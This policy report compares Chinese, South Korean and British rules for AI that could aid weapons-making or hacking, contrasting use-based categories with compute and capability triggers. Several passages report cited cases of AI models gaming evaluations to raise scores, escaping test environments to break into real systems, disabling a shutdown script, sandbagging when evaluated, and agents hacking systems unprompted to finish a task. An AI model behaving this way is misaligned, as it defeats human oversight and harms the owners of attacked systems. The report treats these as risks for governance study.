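# How China, South Korea and the United Kingdom govern AI that could help build weapons or mount cyberattacks

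## Why rules based on use miss weapons and hacking capability

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and public institutions that states use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. Much of it regulates AI according to where it is used. Lawmakers identify places where an AI system could hurt people, such as hospitals, banks and police stations, and write duties for whoever runs AI there. This approach is poorly suited to two dangers. An AI model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and it might help someone break into computers, or break into them by itself.

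China has a national framework, written by its cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), that covers the dangers of both AI-assisted weapons building and cyberattacks. South Korea's AI Basic Act combines a list of sensitive uses with a separate rule for models trained with an enormous amount of computing. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models by agreement with the companies that build them.

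CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; Chinese texts refer instead to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, alone or at a person's direction. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download, run and alter. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, beyond what they could do with other sources such as the internet. Most of the arguments involve uplift, because a chatbot that only repeats a textbook gives no more help than the textbook itself.

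### How a use-based category works

A use-based category is a legal class that an AI system falls into because of what people use it for or the sector they use it in. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law of this kind, lists sensitive uses in an annex, including recruitment. Software that scores jobseekers and recommends some of them to employers would therefore be classed as high-risk. The European Commission reached that conclusion in a nearly identical example, because the software evaluates candidates and its recommendations directly affect who gets referred. The classification does not depend on how well the software performs.

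Systems in this category carry duties for both the firm that sells them (the "provider") and the organisation that uses them (the "deployer"). An employer must tell workers and their representatives before bringing such a tool into the workplace, and must tell the people whose cases it helps to decide, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. After a postponement, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. South Korea's Act has been in force since January 2026, and employment assessments are among the uses that can make a system "high-impact AI", the Korean name for the category, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging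 Technology.

Rules based on use are sensible for hiring because the harm comes from the setting in which the model is used. The same model could rank holiday photographs without harming anyone. The employer is also easy to find and has something to lose. Regulators have time to act because the tool can't harm applicants until the employer starts using it.

### What happens when the same rule meets a chatbot

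Nothing that made the hiring rule work applies to a general chatbot, which can do thousands of tasks. These include working out why a virus culture keeps dying and writing an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to get into the machine running it.

In EU law, an AI system's risk class depends heavily on its "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. No provider sells a chatbot for making weapons. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) separate the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it. A general-purpose chatbot can still be classed as high-risk. If its provider presents it as good for practically everything and does not consistently rule out the sensitive uses, those uses count as intended,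 even if a line in the terms of service excludes them. But the chatbot is then high-risk because of a listed use, such as screening job applicants. Planning an attack is not a listed use, and it is hard to see how it could be, since a government that listed it would be setting requirements for something it wants nobody to do.

The Korean test has the same gap. *Determining High-Impact Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the official guidelines by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, sets out two conditions. The system must be likely to affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and someone must be using it in a listed area. A chatbot that could walk a novice through growing a pathogen easily meets the first condition but fails the second.

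The EU definition of a deployer, which Taylor Wessing quotes, excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". That exemption makes sense for someone planning a holiday, but it may well also cover a man trying to make a toxin in his garage. Even if it doesn't, he won't comply with a deployer's duties, such as notifying workers' representatives.

Rules based on use also apply too late. A use begins when someone puts a system to work, but a model can write exploits as soon as training has given it that ability, while it is still on its developer's own machines and has no customers. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese committee TC260, cites industry reports of models that, while being evaluated, exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it, and broke into real outside systems. Those models were not on the market,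 so a list of uses would not have covered what they did.

### Whether the gap matters

How much this gap matters in practice depends on how much models help attackers beyond what they could find with a search engine. The evidence on this uplift is patchy.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey. More than 100 experts contributed to it. China, South Korea and the United Kingdom all nominated members of its advisory panel, and AISI staff served in its secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its evidence stops before December 2025, which makes it dated in a field that changes this quickly.

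In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against helping with weapons. After testing, none of them could rule out that its model would give meaningful help, though none had shown that it could take a novice all the way to a working weapon. OpenAI called its step precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because further testing might show that the model had reached the company's danger threshold. Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

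Research on whether AI models help people build weapons is mixed. Earlier uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, found small effects or none, generally short of statistical significance. They also had few participants and used models that are now old. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But researchers use stand-in tasks because the real experiment could break national security law or a weapons treaty, and good advice about a protocol does not supply equipment, regulated materials or manual skill. The best models have probably gone from giving no measurable help to giving some, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has to decide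 what to release without knowing how much.

The evidence is firmer for hacking. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and some they had not. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. At that point Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. That is less reassuring now, because TC260 wrote in September 2026 that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks by themselves in research and testing.

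The companies decided on safeguards under policies they had written themselves and can change whenever they like. Use-based categories played no part in those decisions. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law.

### A ban on misuse and a duty on the maker

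Making a biological weapon is a crime in most countries, and so is breaking into a hospital's computers, whether or not a chatbot helped. These laws deter people who mean harm and punish those who are caught, but they don't require anyone to assess an AI model. A duty on the maker of a capable model applies to a company that means no harm, before anyone has misused the model. It requires the company to test the model, add safeguards and perhaps tell the government what the tests found.

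Bans work about as well as one can expect against ordinary crime, but less well when the damage is very large or the culprit is out of reach. Catching the person who released a contagious pathogen does not stop it from spreading, and a hacker may be in a country that won't extradite.

Open-weight models widen the difference between banning misuse and placing duties on developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than from a closed model, and can run the model where no company monitors its use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. A ban on misuse applies equally before and after release, but a duty on the developer must have most of its effect before the weights are published.

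Unlike the ban, the duty can burden legitimate users. Most people who ask how a virus replicates or where a program is weak are students, doctors and engineers who fix security flaws, and safeguards that refuse too many requests hinder their work. Someone therefore has to decide which models are dangerous enough to justify that burden.

### Use, computation and tested capability

Lawmakers must choose which fact about a model triggers the duty. The three candidates are what people use the model for, how much computation went into training it, and what it can do in a test.

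A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply to a model, whatever its use. It is measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Developers can calculate the figure for their own models before release, which solves the timing problem. But training computation is only a proxy for capability, and Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computation when the model is used.

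A capability trigger addresses the danger directly. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which is company policy and not law, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. They then define a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. CBRN and cyber have separate levels. This approach depends on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous ability.

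Three hypothetical models show how these triggers differ. A program for screening CVs would trigger only a rule based on use. A very large translation model could cross a compute threshold but show no weapons capability in any test. A small model tuned on virology papers may have taken little compute to train and have no listed use, so only a capability evaluation would identify it.

Some governments combine rules based on use with rules based on a model's capabilities or the computation behind it. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the European Parliament now describes the AI Act as regulating those models according to their capabilities. South Korea's law bases its rules on both use and computation. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development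 of AI* also lists generative AI among the law's main targets and reports fines of up to 30 million won for certain violations. In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the law, promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

TC260 grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the scale of its use and its level of intelligence, which is close to capability. The grade itself creates no legal duty. In an interview from the week of the Framework's release, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators can assess companies against the Framework, though it is not mandatory (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

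| Country | Instrument | Date | Legal force | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024; revised in 2025 and September 2026 | Guidance, not binding | No legal trigger; risk grades reflect setting, level of intelligence and scale of use |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Enacted January 2025; in force since 22 January 2026 | Binding statute, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Listed uses; generative AI; cumulative training computation |
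| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Founded in 2023; present name since February 2025 | No statutory power over developers | Agreement with a developer to test a model's capabilities |

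## China: a national framework that names the danger

China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks and recommends remedies. TC260 drafts it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and has published a version every September since 2024. The first version covered hacking in a couple of entries in a long list, while the third gives it a section of its own. Official thinking on weapons is harder to follow.

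### Weapons as a misuse of applications

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into two categories. "Inherent" risks are flaws in models, training data and computing systems, while "safety risks in AI applications" come mostly from how people use the technology. The framework puts weapons in the second category, in an entry on dual-use items, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. It warns of uplift without using the term, saying that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

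The framework covers hacking in two entries. The entry on cyberattacks lists tasks an attacker might give a model, such as cracking passwords, writing malicious code, scanning networks and sending phishing emails. The dual-use entry adds "cyber weapons" that automatically find and exploit flaws across a wide range of targets. It makes sense to treat these differently, because a fraudster with better phishing emails is a matter for the police, while a program that can break into thousands of networks is closer to a military weapon. But TC260 set no boundary between the two, and a model that finds software flaws could serve either purpose.

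The Framework recommends three technical measures against the weapons danger. Developers should strictly select training data to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Providers should fit the service to the user's actual situation and remove features open to abuse. They should also get better at tracing how their systems are ultimately used, to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction.

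Cutting features works for a bank's customer service bot, which can lose the ability to write code without any customer noticing. It is much harder with a general chatbot, because people pay to be able to ask it anything, and the feature that explains to a medical student how a nerve agent works can also explain it to a poisoner.

Export licensing officials trace end use, for example by asking where a shipment of machine parts ended up. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do something similar by monitoring conversations, but it cannot monitor users who download the weights.

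Excluding data from training is a different kind of remedy because it changes the model itself before anyone uses it. So although TC260 classified weapons as an application risk, the measure it prescribed doesn't depend on the application. This is the right general approach because rules based on use fit this danger badly, but it is an open question whether a model trained this way will continue to lack the excluded knowledge.

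Version 1.0 ends with a table that pairs each risk with its remedies. The table lists data exclusion as a remedy for bad training data and data leaks, but not for weapons.

| Risk in Version 1.0 | Technical remedy that TC260 pairs with it | Where the remedy acts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of dual-use items (weapons, missiles, cyber weapons) | Cut features open to abuse; trace end use | The service and its users |
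| Abuse for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs | The model's own security |
| Improper or poisoned training data | Several rules on data, including the exclusion of weapons data | The model, during training |

The oddest pairing is for cyberattacks, which the framework matches with protection against tampering. That protection stops an outsider from corrupting a model, but does nothing about a customer who asks the model for an exploit. TC260 assigned the same measure to four of the five cyberspace risks, including the risk that people mistake AI output for human work, so the drafters probably assigned it by default rather than choosing it for each risk.

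In its guidelines for developers, TC260 asks for regular safety tests, with objectives and rules set beforehand, simulations in an isolated environment, and a detailed report with plans for improvement. Developers choose what to test for. TC260 specifically tells them to assess bias and tolerance of outside interference, but still not whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or carry out a cyber intrusion.

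### A register with no number

The governance chapter of Version 1.0 also outlines stronger measures. TC260 proposes to classify AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and to build a testing system around the resulting risk levels. It also proposes to register systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life, from design to maintenance.

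This is the closest the 2024 text comes to a duty on the makers of powerful models regardless of how the models are used. It gives no figure for the threshold and does not specify who keeps the register or what happens to developers who stay off it. It is also unclear what the threshold measures. TC260's own English version uses the word "reasoning", presumably to translate 推理, which is also the technical term for inference, or running a trained model. The threshold could therefore refer to computing power, much as South Korea's does, or to how well the model reasons, which only a capability evaluation could establish. The sentence also covers sensitive industries, so it combines use, computation and capability without settling how any of them would work.

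### Version 2.0 and the control of knowledge

TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, says the new version keeps the same structure but adds detail to each part, mainly by classifying risks more finely and introducing principles for grading them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng writes that it also added "derivative" risks, such as those to employment and ethics, and set out principles for trustworthy AI.

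Version 2.0 also describes the weapons danger differently. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, point to its concern with losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The 2024 text focused on an amateur becoming more capable, while version 2.0 focuses on where the amateur's knowledge comes from. States have long tried to keep such weapons rare by limiting who holds the materials and the expertise. A model that has learned the basic theory from its training data, and can look up more while it answers, may give that expertise to people no state has vetted. Seen this way, data exclusion, which version 2.0 retains, directly addresses the problem.

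In the same document, "loss of control" also means AI escaping human direction. Version 2.0 introduced a governance principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, Wang sees the core aim shifting from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and includes humanity's long-term survival among the things to protect. The two meanings call for different remedies, because a model that never acts without permission could still teach a terrorist chemistry.

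TC260 grades setting, level of intelligence and scale. Scale is a good guide to most harms, since a biased lending model does more damage with ten million customers than with ten, but it is a poor guide to weapons risk, where one malicious user is enough. For that kind of danger, how the ratings are combined matters more than which ratings are chosen. A hypothetical model tuned on virology papers and used by forty researchers would score high on intelligence but low on scale, and its setting, a university department, looks harmless. It would be graded a moderate risk if the three ratings were averaged, but a serious one if the highest rating decided.

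On 15 July 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, according to China Briefing, a business publication. The draft's title refers to applications, so the committee again seems to be starting from where a system is used. That approach makes it easier for a hospital or a bank to grade its own system, but does less to identify a dangerous general-purpose model that has not yet been put to use.

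### Version 3.0 and attacks without an attacker

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafting group included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, other research institutes and companies. The group was plainly alarmed by a year of advances in AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The preface warns of a leap in automated attacks that could reshape the contest between attackers and defenders, and of AI that speeds up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

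TC260's framework now has a separate section on cyberattacks, which lists three risks. The first is the spread of attack capability. Someone with little training can launch a complex attack by typing instructions in ordinary language, and might even build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. The second is that defences lag behind. Conventional security software relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, and TC260 thinks it could fail structurally against attacks that adapt as they go. The third is that AI develops unevenly, which could upset the balance of security capability in cyberspace.

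The last risk involves no human attacker. An agent working on a legitimate task breaks the rules, decides on its own to attack, and hacks into an information system because that helps it finish the task. TC260 warns that, at worst, this could cause a large-scale incident without any advance sign. People now give agents permission to use networks, run programs and change files, so where isolation and monitoring are weak, an agent's bad reasoning leads directly to real operations. A category based on use would miss this case because neither the user nor the task is malicious.

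In 2024 the committee classed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk that might arise "in the future". Two years later it cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse. The drafters acknowledge that the second behaviour challenges the validity of safety testing. It also undermines their own grading, since a model that underperforms on purpose would get too low a rating for intelligence.

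The list of harms that call for timely action has also grown. Version 1.0 listed national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development, and commits its readers to studying common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. Such a sentence is easy to write, but standards committees choose their words slowly, and this one has moved from saying that AI "may" escape control to recording cases in which models did.

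### The wish for better hackers

Chinese officials worry about AI-assisted hacking, but they also want models that are good at finding flaws. 崔 and 王 (2026), in *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变*, reported on a forum held the day version 3.0 came out. Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, said that attack and defence now happen within hours, while the industry takes an average of about 43 days to repair a high-risk flaw. Zhu Wenlei, who runs the security firm Chaitin, said that finding a valuable flaw used to take a handful of top experts. Zhu expects attackers to join the steps into an automated production line, with large numbers of agents working around the clock.

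Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, concluded that China should develop security agents and quickly improve the cybersecurity skills of its large models. This is a reasonable response to a 43-day repair time. But if models need those skills, developers can't use data exclusion, TC260's cleanest remedy for weapons, to prevent hacking. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot that can explain how to make nerve gas, so a developer can leave that knowledge out and make the model only modestly less useful to chemists. Leaving out knowledge of software flaws would deprive defenders of it as well as attackers. The remaining measures depend on who is asking, such as giving security teams the strongest tools first or monitoring how customers use them.

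### Biology as a matter of research ethics

Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave the press a list of five AI risks, which 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reproduces in full. The second is hacking. Wang said that some frontier models have become so good at finding vulnerabilities that they overturn an approach to security built around patching, and that recent cases of models attacking real systems during safety evaluations call for high vigilance.

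Biology comes fourth, under misuse. Wang said that AI lowers the barrier to entering ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to breaches of research ethics. That sentence comes between one about harmful online content and one about jobs, and it doesn't mention weapons or terrorists. It fits a scientist who goes too far, perhaps by editing embryos, better than it fits someone trying to start an epidemic.

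Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, still thought the remark significant. That week's headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was that the regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) credits the CAC's latest framework with recognising such risks, though the evidence Lee links to is Wang's briefing.

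On 15 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that people will use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China takes all AI risks seriously and works to prevent misuse, and pointed to version 3.0, published the day before. 第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) reproduces his answer, which includes no assessment of biological weapons. China's arms control white paper is a little more specific. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it raises the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but not the other ways AI could contribute to CBRN weapons or its misuse for cyberattacks.

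Beijing showed its concern about biological weapons by naming them in its national framework in 2024, before most governments had written anything similar about AI. But its official statements of September 2026 give developers a good deal of information about hacking and almost none about what to do when a customer asks how to grow a pathogen.

### The case for guidance

Chinese officials and scholars don't regard the Framework's lack of legal force as a defect, and their best argument is speed. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, describes a method of "running alongside" the technology, in which the rules change as the systems do and companies can make and correct mistakes inside a sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new products. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li contends that this keeps governance in step with technology. The record partly supports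 this. TC260 published a section on attacks by autonomous agents within months of the incidents that prompted it, whereas the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

Wen Yuheng argues that the level of protection should match the specific risks that emerge as a technology develops, rather than reflect a fixed balance between safety and innovation. Legislators have to set limits in advance and will probably get them wrong, whereas a committee that meets every year can adjust its limits. Wen also expects companies to follow the recommendations voluntarily because doing so earns users' trust.

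Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the CAC published version 2.0 in Chinese and English and presents the Framework as a basis for cooperation across borders. Other governments can borrow from it without adopting a Chinese law. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* adds that many Chinese experts believe their country already has a fairly comprehensive system, spread over several agencies and every stage of the industry. Some of them ask why the United States, which has no basic federal AI law, should lead the conversation on safety.

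These are good arguments for flexible rules, but weaker ones for rules that nobody checks. Li describes a three-part evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine a sample. That would be a serious system, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC technical centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told the same broadcaster that there is still an urgent need to establish routine professional testing of safeguards, as well as tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components.

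In the one set of Chinese test results on hacking safeguards, a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient protection against misuse for cyberattacks, Concordia AI reports. TC260 had described that misuse in 2024, but recommendations alone had evidently not persuaded most developers to guard against it. The amended Cybersecurity Law did not add a duty to do so either, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

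### Content control comes first

China does impose many requirements on AI companies, mostly about the content their models produce for the public. Sheehan and Singer see growing official concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control, but they note that much of the Framework still focuses on content risks. How the authorities rank these dangers matters because companies have limited safety staff.

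Lee thinks China clearly puts political control first. People in the United States argue about safety versus speed, but Lee sees the debate in China as one of control versus speed, where control means the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026 in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development.

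Companies respond to the penalties they face. Lee points out that a developer whose chatbot says the wrong thing about politics may lose future business, and that it is hard to prioritize a catastrophic risk some years away when the firm's survival is already at stake. The think tank that tested the coding models gave losing control of very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

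Wang Lihong's list complicates this account because hacking and runaway models came well ahead of harmful content. One explanation is that hacking threatens what the security agencies already protect. An AI system that can break into a power company or a ministry is a problem for the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, whatever they think about Western debates on AI risk. Biological risk has no comparably powerful agency behind it. Lee places the Ministry of Science and Technology, which helped issue the trial rules on research ethics, in a smaller community that is concerned with frontier risks and has far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. That may be why Wang described the biological danger in terms of research ethics, although this is a guess from a single briefing.

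China's priority on content could also prove useful. Chinese providers already screen their models' output and go through security assessments before releasing them to the public. A company that checks every answer for politically sensitive content has most of the tools it needs to check for help with pathogens. It lacks an instruction to do so and people who can tell a dangerous question about viruses from an ordinary one.

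A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks the Chinese government has moved AI safety much higher on its agenda, with version 2.0 as one sign, but hasn't yet decided what it believes. That fits the events of September 2026. The foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Later that month, according to the White House, China agreed to regular talks with the United States on the most advanced AI and to a channel for reporting incidents.

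### Yellow lines and red lines

The most precise Chinese answer to the weapons problem is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute rather than a ministry, developed it with Concordia AI. The framework starts from what a model can do. Its guiding principle, which the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, is that capability and safety should advance together, as on the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis.

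Evaluators using it consider where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. They then compare the model with two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should add safeguards and limit access. A red line marks a risk the authors consider intolerable, and crossing it means suspending deployment or development. TC260's grades are supposed to lead to measures suited to the risk, whereas the Shanghai scheme ties suspension to a test result.

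The laboratory tested the scheme in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on seven areas of risk. None of the models crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyber offence. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had already crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and they wanted more detailed study of the threats before going further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were in a similar position that year.

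The simulated attacks that TC260 cited in September 2026 suggest that the cyber result is out of date. Concordia AI, which runs a separate platform for monitoring frontier risks, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform weeks earlier, so a change of method may account for part of the rise. Its findings in May were more mixed. Safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

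No company has to use any of this. Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. Some developers now seem to be addressing hacking risks in particular. Concordia AI's headlines from the autumn of 2026 include a staged release of GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model, and curbs on cyber offence at Kimi, the model family of the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Lee notes that DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are used worldwide, reportedly tests for frontier risks internally and does not publish the results.

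## South Korea: a list of high-impact uses and a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on companies whose AI took at least 10^26 FLOP to train and meets two further conditions. TC260 also proposed a computing threshold in 2024, above which AI systems would be registered, but did not specify a number. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen counts generative AI as a separate track. But labeling synthetic images doesn't help prevent the creation of pathogens or exploits, so only the compute threshold and the list of high-impact uses are relevant to weapons and hacking.

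The Act leaves most of the detail to lower-level rules. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the Enforcement Decree supplies thresholds and procedures, ministry notices specify what companies have to document and when to file, and non-binding guidelines add checklists and forms. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the president signed the Decree on 21 January 2026. The Decree and the Act took effect the next day.

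### Ten sensitive areas

Article 2 names ten areas of use for the high-impact category and lets a presidential decree add others. The areas below follow CSET's translation. The examples are illustrations, not official rulings.

| Item | Area in Article 2 | A system it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| a | Energy supply | Software that balances the load on a power grid |
| b | Production of drinking water | A controller that doses chlorine |
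| c | Provision and use of health care | A triage tool in a hospital |
| d | Medical devices, including digital ones | An insulin pump that sets its own dose |
| e | Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities | A monitor for reactor cooling |
| f | Biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest | Face matching against photographs of suspects |
| g | Judgments that greatly affect a person's rights and obligations | Screening of job or loan applications |
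| h | Main operation and management of transport | Railway signalling |
| i | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public | Checks on who qualifies for a benefit |
| j | Student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school | Automatic marking of essays |
| k | Other areas set by presidential decree | Depends on the decree |

The ten named items are all kinds of work that organisations do with AI. The list doesn't cover model capabilities that a stranger could use, such as working out why a toxin keeps degrading or finding a way into a server.

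Item (e) is the only one that touches on a weapons material. Its definitions come from a statute on the physical protection of nuclear facilities and on radiological emergencies, and it concerns running a plant and looking after its fuel safely. It would probably cover an AI system that tracks the fuel in a storage pond, and it might cover the cameras that guard the fuel against theft. It would not cover a chatbot that explains how to steal the fuel or turn it into a bomb, because the chatbot doesn't manage or operate anything.

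Hacking falls outside the list in the same way. The list includes power grids, waterworks, hospitals and railways, which are also what a hostile hacker would most like to break into. But the duties fall on a waterworks that lets AI control its pumps, not on an attacker who uses a model to get into them. The list probably doesn't cover the model's developer either, because it would be odd to say that the developer had supplied AI for producing drinking water. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that the Act covers companies that provide AI products or services but not the users who receive them, and the attacker is a user.

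### Whether a decree could fill the gap

The residual item lets the president add other areas that have a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights. An epidemic clearly has such an impact, but the president can only add an area, such as life-science research. A decree doing so would give universities and drug companies duties for the AI in their laboratories without affecting someone trying to make a pathogen in a garage. Adding cybersecurity would mostly burden the people who defend networks.

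A decree could go further and list the supply of general-purpose models that are good at virology as a high-impact area. This would in effect regulate models by capability, and a company's lawyers would surely question whether a capability counts as an area.

The duties would also be poorly suited to weapons uplift. Providers of high-impact AI must plan for risk, explain how the system works, protect users, assign people to supervise it and keep records of these measures for five years. Those rules suit a loan model, but when AI helps someone build a weapon, other people need protection from the user. A risk management plan could cover misuse, so the duties would have some value, but the ministry would have to write most of the relevant requirements from scratch.

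Lawmakers who want a longer list have instead proposed amending the statute. One of the bills described by 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, would add AI that decides how employers place workers and divide tasks among them.

Defence and national security lie outside the Act. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (ZDNet Korea) that the government will seek separate legislation for them. The exclusion presumably concerns AI for the armed forces and the intelligence services. A commercial chatbot remains a civilian system even if a customer asks it about nerve gas, so the exclusion probably does little to widen the gap for civilian models. However, it does leave hacking tools built for the state outside the Act.

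When the Act took effect, the government said no service in the country was high-impact, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials apparently read the category as covering only fully automated systems. They gave self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which need no human driver in the conditions they are built for, as a future candidate. On that reading, a program that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter might not count as high-impact.

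MSIT has since begun revising its guideline on the category to make providers' obligations clearer, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). In November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, complained that it was still unclear who had to do what under the Act, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang also found the procedures inadequate for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

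### Article 32 and the number

Article 32 applies based on the characteristics of the AI itself, regardless of the sector in which it is used. It binds "AI service providers", which include developers, who make and offer AI, and deployers, who offer products built on another company's AI. It can also bind foreign companies, because the Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market.

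A covered company has to find, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of its AI, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It has to send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, which is a lighter duty than asking for permission. For a chatbot with extensive knowledge of virology, a sensible company might test whether it helps novices more than a search engine does, add filters, watch for suspicious conversations after release, and report all of this to the ministry.

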